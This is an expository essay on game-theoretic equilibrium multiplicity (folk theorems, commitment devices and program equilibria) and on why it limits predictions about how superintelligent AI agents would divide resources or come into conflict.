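# Equilibrium multiplicity and the limits of predicting how superintelligent agents would bargain

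## Games, equilibria and the argument against prediction

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Game theorists usually predict behaviour by looking for an equilibrium, in which nobody has a reason to act differently given what everybody else is doing. Some games have exactly one equilibrium, but many have several, often with very different payoffs. This is called equilibrium multiplicity. Economists have known about it for decades, and it has recently begun to interest researchers who think about superintelligent agents, meaning AI systems far more capable than any human. It would be useful to know how several such agents would divide territory, energy or influence among themselves if they ever had to, and whether they would fight, but multiplicity appears to make both hard to predict.

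### Fight or relinquish

*Nash Equilibrium* (Osborne 2002) defines a game as a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and each player's preferences over all combinations of actions. Numbers called payoffs represent these preferences, with higher numbers for outcomes the player likes better. A strategy is a player's complete plan for the game. In the simplest games, each player acts once without seeing what the others do, so a strategy is just an action.

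*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) contains an example that works well as a simple model of a contest over resources. Each of two players either fights or relinquishes. Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell below.

| | Player 2 fights | Player 2 relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 fights | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| Player 1 relinquishes | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Player 1 gets nothing by relinquishing, whatever player 2 does, but gets 2 by fighting if player 2 fights and 10 if player 2 relinquishes. Fighting is therefore strictly dominant, meaning that it does better whatever the other player does. The same holds for player 2, so if the two meet only once, the only prediction from theory is that both fight and each gets 2.

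That outcome is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategy for each player such that no player can gain by changing only their own. A player who switched from fighting to relinquishing would see their payoff drop from 2 to 0. In each of the other three cells, at least one player is relinquishing and would gain by fighting instead.

A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the other players can hold that player to, assuming the player responds as well as possible. Player 2 can hurt player 1 most by fighting, and player 1's best response is to fight back, so player 1's minmax payoff is 2. Any payoff at least that high is called individually rational, which means only that the player could not have guaranteed more against the most hostile opposition.

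An outcome is Pareto efficient if no possible change would make one player better off without making another worse off. Whether (2, 2) is efficient depends on which changes count as possible. No single cell of the table is better for both players, but if they could toss a fair coin to decide who relinquishes, each would expect 5, the average of 10 and 0, and (2, 2) would be inefficient. In a single meeting with no means of enforcement, however, the players can't rely on the coin toss, because the loser does better by fighting and getting 2 than by relinquishing and getting 0.

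Kalai and colleagues use the game as a hard case for their theorem. No cell of the table gives both players more than 2, yet to prove the theorem they must show that payoffs such as (5, 5) are attainable in equilibrium. The payoff pairs that are both feasible and individually rational fill a triangle with corners at (2, 2), (2, 8) and (8, 2). Under the conditions of the folk theorems, which concern players who meet repeatedly or can bind themselves in advance, every point of that triangle is an equilibrium outcome, whereas players who meet once and cannot bind themselves have only one.

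### Bach or Stravinsky

Other games have several equilibria even when the players meet only once. In Osborne's standard example, two people want to go to a concert together. One prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky, but each would rather hear the composer they like less with the other person than hear their favourite alone.

| | Second player goes to Bach | Second player goes to Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
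| First player goes to Bach | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First player goes to Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

It is a Nash equilibrium for both players to go to Bach, and another for both to go to Stravinsky, because in each case a player who switched alone would be worse off. Both equilibria are Pareto efficient, but the players disagree about which is better. Neither player has a dominant strategy, because where each should go depends on where the other goes.

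To see how much the players can work out by thinking, suppose that each is rational, meaning that each chooses what is best given some belief about the other, and that their rationality is common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the idea with a class whose students have each heard privately that the instructor will be late. Each may think that nobody else has heard, but once one of them mentions it aloud, they all know that they all know.

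Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently arrived at the notion of a rationalizable strategy. This is a strategy a player could choose if we assume only that players are rational, believe the others are rational, believe the others believe this, and so on without end. A player can justify such a strategy by a guess about what the other will do. The guess can be wrong, as long as it rests on a plausible guess about what the other is guessing, which can also be wrong, and so on.

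Iterated elimination removes every strictly dominated strategy from a game, then removes any that have become strictly dominated in the smaller game, and repeats until there are none left to remove. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), rational players who share a common belief in one another's rationality will choose only strategies that survive this procedure, and every combination of surviving strategies is consistent with such beliefs. In fight or relinquish, the procedure removes relinquishing for both players, so the only remaining outcome is that both fight. In Bach or Stravinsky, it removes nothing, so all four outcomes remain, including the two in which each player attends a concert alone.

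The players can easily end up at different concerts. If each thinks the other equally likely to go to either one, the Bach lover expects a payoff of 1 from going to Bach (half a chance of 2) and only 0.5 from going to Stravinsky. The reverse holds for the Stravinsky lover, so both go to their favourite and get nothing, though neither has made a mistake in reasoning. The same thing can happen in Chicken, which is a closer model of a standoff. Holding firm is best against someone who yields and disastrous against someone who also holds firm. With the payoffs in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on common knowledge, holding firm is rational for a player who thinks the chance that the other will yield is above two thirds, so two players who are both that confident will collide.

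A Nash equilibrium differs from a merely rationalizable outcome in that the players' beliefs about each other are correct. Osborne states this explicitly and attributes the correct beliefs to long experience of playing the game against opponents drawn at random from a large population. This describes buyers and sellers reasonably well, but it is less clear whether anything similar holds in a first encounter between two new kinds of agent.

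### Multiplicity, miscoordination and waste

Three claims about a game are logically separate: that it has many equilibria, that the players may fail to coordinate on one of them, and that some equilibria are bad for everyone. Discussions of this subject often conflate them, although evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

Multiplicity is a property of the game, so Bach or Stravinsky has several equilibria even if its players always coordinate. Miscoordination occurs when players follow strategies from different equilibria, so that their demands or expectations clash. Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, describes an equilibrium as a self-enforcing contract, because each agent wants to keep to its part if it believes that the others are playing the same equilibrium. When players miscoordinate, that belief is false. Conitzer and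 Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, worry that each AI system might pick an equilibrium slightly better for itself than for the rest, and that the resulting combination would not be an equilibrium and would serve no one well.

Agents can reach a wasteful outcome without miscoordinating, even when a game has only one equilibrium. Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of two AI agents that jointly provide a service, each choosing a quality level from 0 to 7. The lower choice determines the service's quality. Each agent's payoff is that quality plus a bonus, which is 4 for the agent that chose lower, or 2 each if they tie. If both choose 7, each gets 9. But an agent that drops to 6 while the other stays at 7 gets 10, and the same incentive to undercut exists at every level above 0. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, which gives each a payoff of 2, and 0 is also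 the only rationalizable choice. Economists call this game the Traveler's Dilemma. A single round of fight or relinquish is wasteful in the same way, at least compared with the coin toss.

Bach or Stravinsky also has a wasteful equilibrium, in which the players randomise. If each goes to their own favourite concert with probability two thirds, neither can gain by changing those odds alone, so this is a third Nash equilibrium. If payoffs can be averaged, each player expects a payoff of two thirds, which is less than either would get by giving in and joining the other at the other's favourite concert. They miss each other five times in nine, but this is not miscoordination in the strict sense, because both are following the same equilibrium.

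Multiplicity alone does not imply conflict. An outsider may not know whether a couple will choose Bach or Stravinsky and still be quite sure that they will go together. Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, points out that the coordination problem disappears if one player visibly chooses first, since the other then gains nothing by going elsewhere. Talking beforehand can also help. Bernheim observes that players who have agreed on a Nash equilibrium will naturally carry it out, even if they cannot enforce the agreement. He adds in a footnote that the talks are presumably a game themselves, which may raise the same problem again.

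Not all conflict comes from multiplicity. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, call conflict costly when all the agents involved would prefer some other outcome, and ask why intelligent agents would ever end up in it. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, the Center on Long-Term Risk's introduction to the same series, lists miscoordination as one cause, along with the inability to make credible commitments, the inability to disclose private information, and preferences that favour conflict. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, go further and treat miscoordination, conflict and collusion as separate kinds of failure.

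### The argument

Torges applies this reasoning to the Cuban Missile Crisis, arguing that even a superintelligent Kennedy and a superintelligent Khrushchev would have had no guarantee of reaching a settlement, because bargaining skill does not determine which of many acceptable deals two bargainers should choose. Torges imagines one agent making another a take-it-or-leave-it offer of a share of some territory, with war if the other refuses. If the two disagree about what share is acceptable, and the responder has a policy of refusing unfair offers so that others cannot exploit it, they end up in a war that neither wanted.

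Torges concludes that developers should coordinate before they build such systems. Largely the same material also supports a more sceptical conclusion about what anyone can know. The argument has the following steps.

1. Rationality, and common knowledge of it, allow many outcomes.
2. No further principle of rationality picks one of them.
3. Priors, focal points and history do pick one, and theory cannot supply them.
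4. Nobody can now observe those facts about future superintelligent agents.

Conclusion: nobody can predict which outcome would occur, or whether there would be conflict, and nobody can test a claim about either.

A prior here is the set of probabilities an agent starts with before it sees evidence about its counterpart. A focal point is an option that players converge on because it stands out to all of them, even though the payoffs do not favour it. This section explains what a defender of each premise must accept, and later sections test the premises.

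Premise 1 has to be about the games that superintelligent agents would face, because it is false for some games, such as a single round of fight or relinquish. Repetition and commitment therefore matter a great deal, since they can turn even that game into one with a triangle of equilibria.

Premise 2 is a stronger claim than that no one has yet found the right principle. Bernheim held that even a technique that always isolated a single equilibrium would be a hypothesis about psychology, not a characterisation of rationality. Torges adds that trying to agree on a rule for choosing among equilibria leads to a regress, because any rule favours one side over the other, and agents who disagree about the outcome therefore have reason to disagree about the rule too. Torges allows that advanced agents might reason their way to a rule both could accept, but sees no guarantee that their development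 would favour agents of that kind.

Under premise 3, something does settle the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on epistemic game theory mentions a game's historical, evolutionary or cultural setting as a possible source of the correct beliefs that equilibrium requires. For a machine-learning system, the equivalent might be quite arbitrary. Torges suggests that its priors could depend on the random numbers used to start its training, or on which other agents it happened to train against.

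Premise 4 is a claim about the current evidence, and the argument's use of the word "tested" depends entirely on it. Someone could accept the other three premises and still think that experiments on today's systems reveal a good deal about later ones.

The part of the conclusion about conflict also needs more support than the part about division. The conflict part follows only if the first two premises leave both peaceful and violent outcomes open, and if nothing is known about which kind is more likely. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, though he finds several popular arguments for this overconfident. Someone can hold such a view without having any opinion about how the agents would divide what they are bargaining over.

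## Why repeated games have so many equilibria

A single round of fight or relinquish has only one equilibrium because no later rounds follow. If the same two players meet repeatedly, each can base their action on what the other did before, so a player tempted to fight has to consider how the other will respond in later rounds. Game theorists call the single round the stage game and the whole sequence the repeated game.

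The discount factor, written δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight a player puts on a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. A payoff two rounds away has weight δ², and so on. A low δ can reflect impatience or doubt about whether there will be a next round. The discount factor also depends on how long a round lasts. An agent that values a payoff next year at 95% of the same payoff today has a δ of 0.95 if it acts once a year and about 0.9999 if it acts every day.

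Game theorists usually multiply the discounted sum of payoffs by 1 − δ to get an average payoff. A player who receives 5 in every round then has an average payoff of 5, whatever δ is.

### The folk theorem

Game theorists knew the basic result in the 1950s, before anyone had published it, which is why they call it a folk theorem. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) states it roughly as follows. If the players discount the future little enough, any feasible combination of payoffs that gives each player strictly more than their minmax payoff can be the average payoffs in a Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game.

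A combination of payoffs is feasible if the players can produce it by playing one cell of the payoff table or mixing several in some proportion. No equilibrium can give a player less than their minmax payoff, because the player could do better by responding as well as possible in every round. The theorem therefore covers almost every feasible combination that this argument doesn't rule out.

The folk theorem requires that players see what the others did in earlier rounds and that they not know of a final round in advance. How high the discount factor δ must be depends on the payoffs they are aiming for. Fudenberg and Maskin also let players condition their actions on a public lottery, though players without one can come close to the same payoffs by switching between cells of the payoff matrix over time.

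Rasmusen (1992) points out that "many", "outcome" and "equilibrium" all need definitions, and that different definitions have produced different folk theorems. The definition of equilibrium matters most for this question. A Nash equilibrium can rest on an empty threat, which is a punishment the punisher would not want to carry out when the time came. A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules this out because the strategies must form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including histories the players never expect to see.

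Friedman proved the simplest theorem of this stricter kind in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971). If every player prefers some feasible payoffs to those of a Nash equilibrium of the stage game, then sufficiently patient players can get them in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin extended this to all feasible payoffs above the minmax level. Their extension holds for two players, and for three or more if the set of payoffs has as many dimensions as there are players. In *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (1998), Benoît and Krishna sum up this literature by calling the set of equilibrium outcomes "essentially unrestricted" when the future matters enough.

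### The proof in fight or relinquish

The proof starts with a target payoff, say about 5 for each player. No cell of the table gives them that, but they can take turns. Player 1 fights while player 2 relinquishes, then they swap, and so on. One player's payoffs then run 10, 0, 10, 0 and the other's run 0, 10, 0, 10.

Next, the players need a punishment. If either fails to relinquish when it is their turn, both fight forever after. Kalai and colleagues mention this arrangement in passing, as the way repetition would solve the problem that they solve by commitment in their theorem.

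Now check whether anyone wants to deviate. The player whose turn it is to fight is getting 10 and has no reason to. The player whose turn it is to relinquish gets 0 now and 10 in the next round, which comes to an average of 10δ/(1 + δ). Fighting instead would bring 2 now and 2 in every later round, an average of 2. Relinquishing is therefore worthwhile if

10δ/(1 + δ) ≥ 2, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/4.

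If δ is the chance of another round, a 25% chance is enough.

Finally, the punishment must itself be worth carrying out. Here it is, because fighting is the best response to someone who will fight whatever happens. The equilibrium is therefore subgame perfect, and Friedman's theorem covers it.

The same method supports unequal divisions. Suppose player 1 fights alone for three rounds out of every four and player 2 for one. At the start of the three rounds, player 2 expects 0, 0, 0 and then 10. Player 2 will go along with this if

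10δ³/(1 + δ + δ² + δ³) ≥ 2, or 4δ³ ≥ 1 + δ + δ²,

which requires a δ of about 0.87. Player 1 needs a δ of only about 0.2, having to give way so rarely. The table below gives the corresponding figures for other cycles, all of them backed by permanent fighting.

| Rounds that each player fights alone (player 1 : player 2) | Payoffs averaged over the cycle | Lowest δ that works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 5, 5 | 0.25 |
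| 2 : 1 | 6.67, 3.33 | 0.64 |
| 3 : 1 | 7.5, 2.5 | 0.87 |
| 4 : 1 | 8, 2 | none below 1 |

A player whose share is close to 2 loses little if fighting becomes permanent, so only a very patient player will accept the bad rounds. In the last row, player 2 would get no more from the arrangement than from fighting, and would have to wait for it.

These thresholds depend on the order of the rounds as well as on the division. Order matters because a player is most tempted to deviate at the start of a long run of bad rounds. *Refundable Deposits* (2026) includes a recent version of the standard remedy. Sufficiently patient players can reach any feasible payoffs above their worst stage-game equilibrium payoffs without a lottery, by following a sequence of actions ordered so that each player's payoff from the remaining rounds stays close to the target.

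Permanent fighting, with payoffs of (2, 2), is also an equilibrium, whatever the value of δ. If each player's strategy is to fight in every round regardless of what has happened, a player who relinquishes as a peace offering loses 2 and does not change what the other does. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, even if both are patient and know that taking turns would give them more than twice as much.

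### Patience and foresight

A player who deviates gains in one round and loses in all the later ones. As the discount factor δ rises, the later losses count for more while the gain stays the same, so punishments deter deviations they could not deter before. This works for any target payoffs above the minmax payoffs, whether they are fair, lopsided or wasteful, so patience makes more arrangements stable without favouring any of them.

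In fight or relinquish, the set of equilibrium payoffs expands all at once when δ reaches 1/4. A player who relinquishes gives up at least 2 in the current round. That player's average payoff in later rounds can be at most 8 and at least 2, so the prospect of better treatment later is worth at most 6 per round. If δ is below 1/4, this is too little to make anyone relinquish, and permanent fighting is the only equilibrium outcome. At exactly 1/4, taking turns gives average payoffs of 8 to the player who fights first and 2 to the other. The three corners of the triangle are then all equilibrium payoffs: (8, 2) if player 1 fights first, (2, 8) if player 2 does, and (2, 2) if both fight forever. A single public lottery at the start can choose among these three equilibria with any odds, so every point of the triangle can be achieved in expectation.

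In a repeated game with a public lottery, making the players more patient never removes an equilibrium payoff. *The use of public randomization in discounted repeated games* (2010) contrasts this with games that have no lottery, where greater patience sometimes does remove a payoff, at least when players do not randomise.

Superintelligent agents would presumably look further ahead than people do, and they could respond to one another much faster. Both would push δ towards 1. Judging by this theorem alone, greater capability therefore makes the outcome harder to predict.

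### When punishment hurts the punisher

Fight or relinquish is an easy case because the harshest punishment is also the stage game's equilibrium. In other games, players may have to hurt themselves to punish someone else. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example with the following payoffs.

| | Player 2 plays C | Player 2 plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays C | 1, 1 | 0, −2 |
| Player 1 plays D | −2, 0 | −1, −1 |

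Each player's minmax payoff is 0, which the other can enforce by playing D. But a punisher who plays D against C loses 2 in every round, while the victim gets 0. Players could threaten to punish anyone who refuses to punish, and then anyone who refuses to carry out that second punishment, and so on, but each punishment would have to last longer than the one before. This scheme fails when players discount future payoffs, because rounds in the distant future hardly count.

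In Fudenberg and Maskin's solution, both players punish each other at the same time for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the original plan. If either fails to punish, the punishment starts again. Players accept the punishment because completing it is the only way to get back to something better.

In this example, C is strictly dominant, and two players who always play it get 1 each in every round. Yet there is also a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which they average only 0.1. Suppose that in each round a public lottery instructs both to play C with probability 55% and both to play D with probability 45%, and that any disobedience is followed by a round in which both play D. A player instructed to play D can gain 1 by playing C, but the next round is then worth −1 instead of an average of 0.1. If δ is at least 10/11, or about 0.91, the discounted loss is at least as large as the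 gain. Repetition can thus sustain mutual harm that rational players would never inflict if they played only once. This cannot happen in fight or relinquish, because (2, 2) already gives each player the least they can be made to accept.

With three or more players, there may be no way for all of them to punish one another at once. In Fudenberg and Maskin's construction, the other players instead punish the deviator for a while and then receive a small permanent bonus. This requires the condition on dimensions, which makes it possible to reward the punishers without also rewarding the deviator. Their example of a game that fails the condition has three players who each choose one of two actions, and all receive 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other, but they also get 0 and cannot be rewarded separately afterward.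 However patient the players are, no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives them an average payoff below 1/4. Fudenberg and Maskin regard such games as degenerate, but agents with identical goals would be in this position.

### Existence, probability and the final round

The folk theorem shows which outcomes can be equilibria, but not how likely each one is. Permanent fighting may be more likely than most other outcomes, even though it is only one corner of a triangle with infinitely many points, because it requires no agreement about whose turn it is. Abreu and Pearce (2007) reach a corresponding conclusion about bargaining in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*. If two players can offer each other enforceable contracts while they go on interacting, a folk theorem applies, and theory alone does not predict how they will split the gains.

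Watching the players for a while may not help much either. Suppose they both relinquish for ten rounds and get nothing. With a δ of 0.95, this seemingly irrational play can be the start of a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which they take turns from the eleventh round onwards, but fight forever if anyone deviates before then. An observer can test a specific hypothesis about the players' strategies, but the hypothesis that they are in some equilibrium rules out very little over a short period.

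If the players know which round is last, the only equilibrium outcome of fight or relinquish is fighting in every round, even if the game lasts a million rounds. Both players fight in the last round because no later round remains in which to punish them. Nothing they do in the second-to-last round can change this, so they fight then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

But this escape from multiplicity fails if the stage game has several equilibria with different payoffs for each player, as Bach or Stravinsky does, because the players can then use the choice among them in the final rounds as a reward or a punishment. It also fails if the players have slight doubts about each other's rationality. Fudenberg and Maskin suppose that each player has a small chance of being a "crazy" type who follows a fixed rule, for example one who takes turns until somebody deviates and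 then fights forever. In a long enough game, sane players will go along with the rule until near the end. By varying the rule, Fudenberg and Maskin recover approximately all the payoffs that infinite repetition allows in two-player games.

An infinite horizon does not guarantee multiplicity either. Benoît and Krishna consider a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 5 and leaves the other with −3. The game never ends, but the discount factor starts near 1 and gradually falls towards 1/2. The only equilibrium payoff is 0 for both players, however slow the decline. If defecting alone brings 4 instead of 5, every feasible and individually rational payoff can arise in equilibrium when the decline is slow enough. At a discount factor of 1/2, the threat of permanent defection is just strong enough to deter a player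 who would get 4 by defecting, but not one who would get 5. When the payoff is 5, cooperation must therefore break down eventually, and expecting this undermines cooperation in every earlier round.

### Imperfect monitoring and Blackwell equilibria

So far the players have seen each other's actions perfectly. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes a prisoner's dilemma in which the players see only a public signal, such as a market price. The signal is good with probability 90% if both cooperate, 80% if one defects and 10% if both do. If the players base their strategies on this signal, their payoffs stay below the efficient level however patient they are. A bad signal does not reveal who defected, so the only way to deter defection is to punish both players. Bad signals also occur in 10% of rounds when both cooperate, so the players are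 sometimes punished when neither has defected. If signals helped to identify who defected, the players could shift payoffs from the suspect to the other player without reducing their combined payoff, and under suitable conditions the folk theorem would hold again.

Requiring subgame perfection, the obvious refinement, does very little to shrink the set of equilibrium payoffs. In *Nash and Perfect Equilibria of Discounted Repeated Games*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1990) note that the Nash and subgame-perfect payoffs are the same in the limit as δ approaches 1, and give conditions under which they already coincide at lower values of δ.

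Many equilibria in the literature work only if the players know the exact discount factor, which is a strong assumption. Cavounidis and colleagues instead study Blackwell equilibria, in which the same strategies must remain an equilibrium at every discount factor above some threshold. The name comes from David Blackwell, who introduced the corresponding idea for a single decision-maker in 1962.

The requirement mainly restricts randomising. A player randomises willingly only when indifferent between the actions, and if that indifference depends on later rewards, a slight change in δ destroys it. Cavounidis and colleagues find that players who observe actions perfectly can therefore randomise only between actions that are equally good in the current round. This can weaken punishments. In one of their examples, the ordinary minmax payoff is 0.5, but under the restriction punishers can only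 hold the player to 0.75. With minmax payoffs adjusted in this way, the folk theorem still holds, provided that the set of payoffs has full dimension. In fight or relinquish, no adjustment is needed. Taking turns involves no randomising, and it remains an equilibrium at every δ from 1/4 upwards.

With imperfect public signals and no public lottery, the restriction is tighter. In almost all games, players can randomise only if they are playing an equilibrium of the stage game. A folk theorem still holds for a somewhat smaller set of payoffs if signals are informative enough.

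The result changes when each player receives a private signal about the other's action and the signals are independent given the actions played. In a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma and fight or relinquish, the only Blackwell equilibrium outcome is then the stage-game equilibrium in every round. Suppose player 1 is meant to punish after a bad signal. Player 2 cannot tell which signal player 1 received, and so cannot reward player 1 for responding to it correctly. Player 1 will therefore act on the signal only if indifferent between punishing and not punishing, and in these games any such indifference disappears when δ changes.

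For fight or relinquish, this gives a unique prediction of permanent conflict, but it depends on strong assumptions. Cavounidis and colleagues describe the independence of the signals as a special case. They also cite an earlier folk theorem for the prisoner's dilemma with independent signals, which holds if the strategies do not have to work at every high discount factor. The result also does not extend to every game with private signals. In a version of Chicken where each signal is correct 90% of the time, they construct a Blackwell equilibrium in which both players yield in every odd-numbered round.

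## Why the power to commit does not narrow the outcomes

Bargaining between agents that can bind themselves in advance can have many equilibria even if they meet only once, because each agent can make its actions depend on how the other has bound itself. People do this in a limited way with contracts and with representatives who have fixed instructions. AI systems may find it easier. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research agenda on safe Pareto improvements (changes to how agents bargain that leave none of them worse off) gives the example of an AI that deploys subagents bound to instructions that other parties can audit.

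A binding commitment removes options, which sometimes makes the outcome easier to predict, as when one player in Bach or Stravinsky visibly chooses first. In fight or relinquish, however, a simple commitment achieves nothing. A player who commits to fighting only promises what the other player expected anyway, and a player who commits to relinquishing gets 0. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) makes the same point about the prisoner's dilemma, in which no one-sided commitment leads to mutual cooperation. Conditional commitments do help in these games. They are binding policies whose actions depend on what the other players have committed to.

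### Commitments that respond to commitments

Conditional commitments can easily become circular. Kalai and colleagues imagine two retailers who each advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices is consistent with both advertisements. If both players in a game commit to copying each other's action, their commitments do not determine what either will do. If one commits to copying and the other to doing the opposite, no pair of actions is consistent with both commitments.

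Kalai and colleagues avoid the problem by making each commitment respond to the other player's commitment rather than to the resulting action. Before the game, each player privately picks a commitment device from a list that both know. A fixed rule assigns each player an action for every possible pair of devices, so there is always exactly one result. In their example, a divorcing couple faces a prisoner's dilemma. Each spouse can hire a flexible lawyer, who cooperates with other flexible lawyers and is aggressive towards everyone else, or a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse for either spouse, and if both do so, they cooperate.

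Using a device is voluntary. A player can instead choose an action directly, and that action does not depend on the other player's device. That device can detect that the player has not committed, but it cannot detect or respond to the action the player chooses.

Voluntary commitment devices can add to a game's possible equilibrium outcomes but cannot remove any. Suppose player 2 fights without committing. No device that player 1 picks can change this, so player 1 still cannot do better than fight. The same reasoning applies to any equilibrium of any original game.

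### Five each in a single meeting

Suppose the list contains just two devices, 0 and 1. If both players pick a device and the numbers match, player 1 fights and player 2 relinquishes. If the numbers differ, player 2 fights and player 1 relinquishes. Either device makes its player fight an opponent who has not committed. The game of choosing devices then has the following payoffs.

| | Player 2 picks 0 | Player 2 picks 1 | Player 2 fights, uncommitted | Player 2 relinquishes, uncommitted |
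|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 picks 0 | 10, 0 | 0, 10 | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| Player 1 picks 1 | 0, 10 | 10, 0 | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| Player 1 fights, uncommitted | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| Player 1 relinquishes, uncommitted | 0, 10 | 0, 10 | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

It is an equilibrium for each player to pick 0 or 1 with equal probability. If player 2 does so, the chance of a match is one half whichever number player 1 picks, so player 1 expects 5 either way. If player 1 declined to commit, it would get only 2 by fighting or 0 by relinquishing. The same holds for player 2, so both players expect 5, even though they meet only once and no third party tosses a coin for them. The loser would prefer to fight once the numbers are revealed, but the device has already fixed the loser's action.

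The bottom right of the table still contains the original game, and both players fighting without commitment is still an equilibrium. If player 2 fights without committing, player 1 gets 2 from using either device or from fighting uncommitted, so player 1 gains nothing by switching.

The full construction lets each player name a lottery, which sets the odds for who fights alone, and a number between 0 and 1. To run the lottery, the devices add the two numbers and drop any whole part. If both players name the lottery that gives player 1 an 80% chance, player 1 fights alone whenever the result is below 0.8. Numbers of 0.7 and 0.6 add up to 1.3, which leaves 0.3, so player 1 fights alone. As long as one player picks a number completely at random, so is the result, whatever the other picks. If the players name different lotteries, or if either declines to commit, both fight.

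Every point of the triangle that repetition made attainable is now an equilibrium outcome of a single meeting. Kalai and colleagues prove the same for every two-player game with finitely many actions. They call the result a commitment folk theorem because one list of devices supports all the feasible, individually rational payoffs. The list usually has to be infinite to cover them all exactly, but a finite list is enough if the players only use probabilities in fixed steps, such as 1%.

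The construction also makes miscoordination easy. If one player names a 70:30 lottery and the other names a 50:50 lottery, they fight, just as if neither could commit. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their equilibria demand a lot of coordination because there are so many of them. They find it hard to imagine two parties signing the same contract without talking first, but consider it fairly likely if the parties can talk, even if nothing they say is binding. That may be true of a house sale, where the parties can keep talking until they agree, but it is less clear what happens when each prefers a different contract and can commit before the talks end.

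### Programs that read each other

A computer program is a natural commitment device because it can read another program before it acts. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) studied games in which each player submits a program that reads the other programs' text and then chooses an action. For the prisoner's dilemma, Tennenholtz proposed a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting a different one, because the other player's program would then defect. Tennenholtz called such a combination of programs a program equilibrium.

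In this setting too, every feasible and individually rational payoff combination is an equilibrium outcome, but "feasible" has a narrower meaning. Tennenholtz's programs can randomise, but only independently of each other, so they cannot toss a common coin. In fight or relinquish, if both programs fight with probability p, each player expects

10p(1 − p) + 2p² = 10p − 8p².

Each player's expected payoff peaks at 3.125, when p is 5/8. It is below 5 because the programs both fight 39% of the time and both relinquish 14% of the time. For the same reason, neither player can get more than 4.5 without pushing the other below 2. With a common lottery, that limit is 8.

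Kalai and colleagues found the same maximum of 3.125 in a slightly more complicated version of the game. They attribute the gap to Tennenholtz's assumption that each player submits one particular program. In their own model, players choose at random among devices, which allows two independent choices to produce a joint lottery. The smaller set is still infinite and contains (2, 2).

### Programs that simulate each other

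Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that two programs that cooperate by comparing their texts will defect against each other if different people write them slightly differently, even if the difference does not affect what they do. A program could instead cooperate if it can prove that the other will cooperate, but such proofs may be impossible when the other program is a large neural network.

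Cooper and colleagues instead study programs that simulate each other. The simplest one cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the other program and cooperates if the simulated program does. The simulated program may start its own simulation, and so on, but eventually one of them cooperates outright and the chain ends.

A chain of simulations works much like a repeated game, with each simulation as an earlier round. The probability of another round is 1 − ε, which corresponds to the discount factor δ. Cooper and colleagues designed programs that can remember several simulated rounds and deal with more than one opponent. When these programs share a source of random numbers, the folk theorem holds again, and they can support any feasible payoffs that give each player strictly more than their minmax payoff, as long as ε is small enough.

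In fight or relinquish, ε does not have to be very small. Suppose the common random numbers determine who relinquishes in each simulated round, and any disobedience leads to permanent fighting. A player whose turn it is to relinquish gets 0 now and an average of 5 later, compared with 2 for fighting now and in every later round. Relinquishing is worthwhile if 5δ ≥ 2, so ε can be as high as 0.6.

Without common random numbers, the set of supportable outcomes shrinks. Consider an arrangement in which player 1 fights with probability 3/4 and player 2 with probability 1/2, which gives them expected payoffs of 4.5 and 2. Tennenholtz's programs can support this because they detect any change in the text. But suppose player 2 submits a program that always fights in 1% of cases and otherwise fights with probability 1/2 as before. In that 1% of cases, player 2's expected payoff rises from 2 to 4,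 a gain of 0.02 overall. Player 1's program detects the deviation in its simulations about 1% of the time and then fights with certainty. The two programs randomise independently, so these are not the same 1% of cases. The punishment lowers player 2's expected payoff by only 0.01, so player 2 still gains from deviating.

The table below compares the results for fight or relinquish. The last row applies the general condition that Cooper and colleagues derive for their programs.

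| Kind of commitment | Most that both players can get if they get the same | Most that one player can get |
|---|---|---|
| Devices, chosen at random (Kalai and colleagues) | 5 | 8 |
| Programs that compare texts (Tennenholtz) | 3.125 | 4.5 |
| Programs that simulate, with common random numbers (Cooper and colleagues) | 5 | just under 8 |
| Programs that simulate, without common random numbers (Cooper and colleagues) | about 3.1 | about 3.6 |

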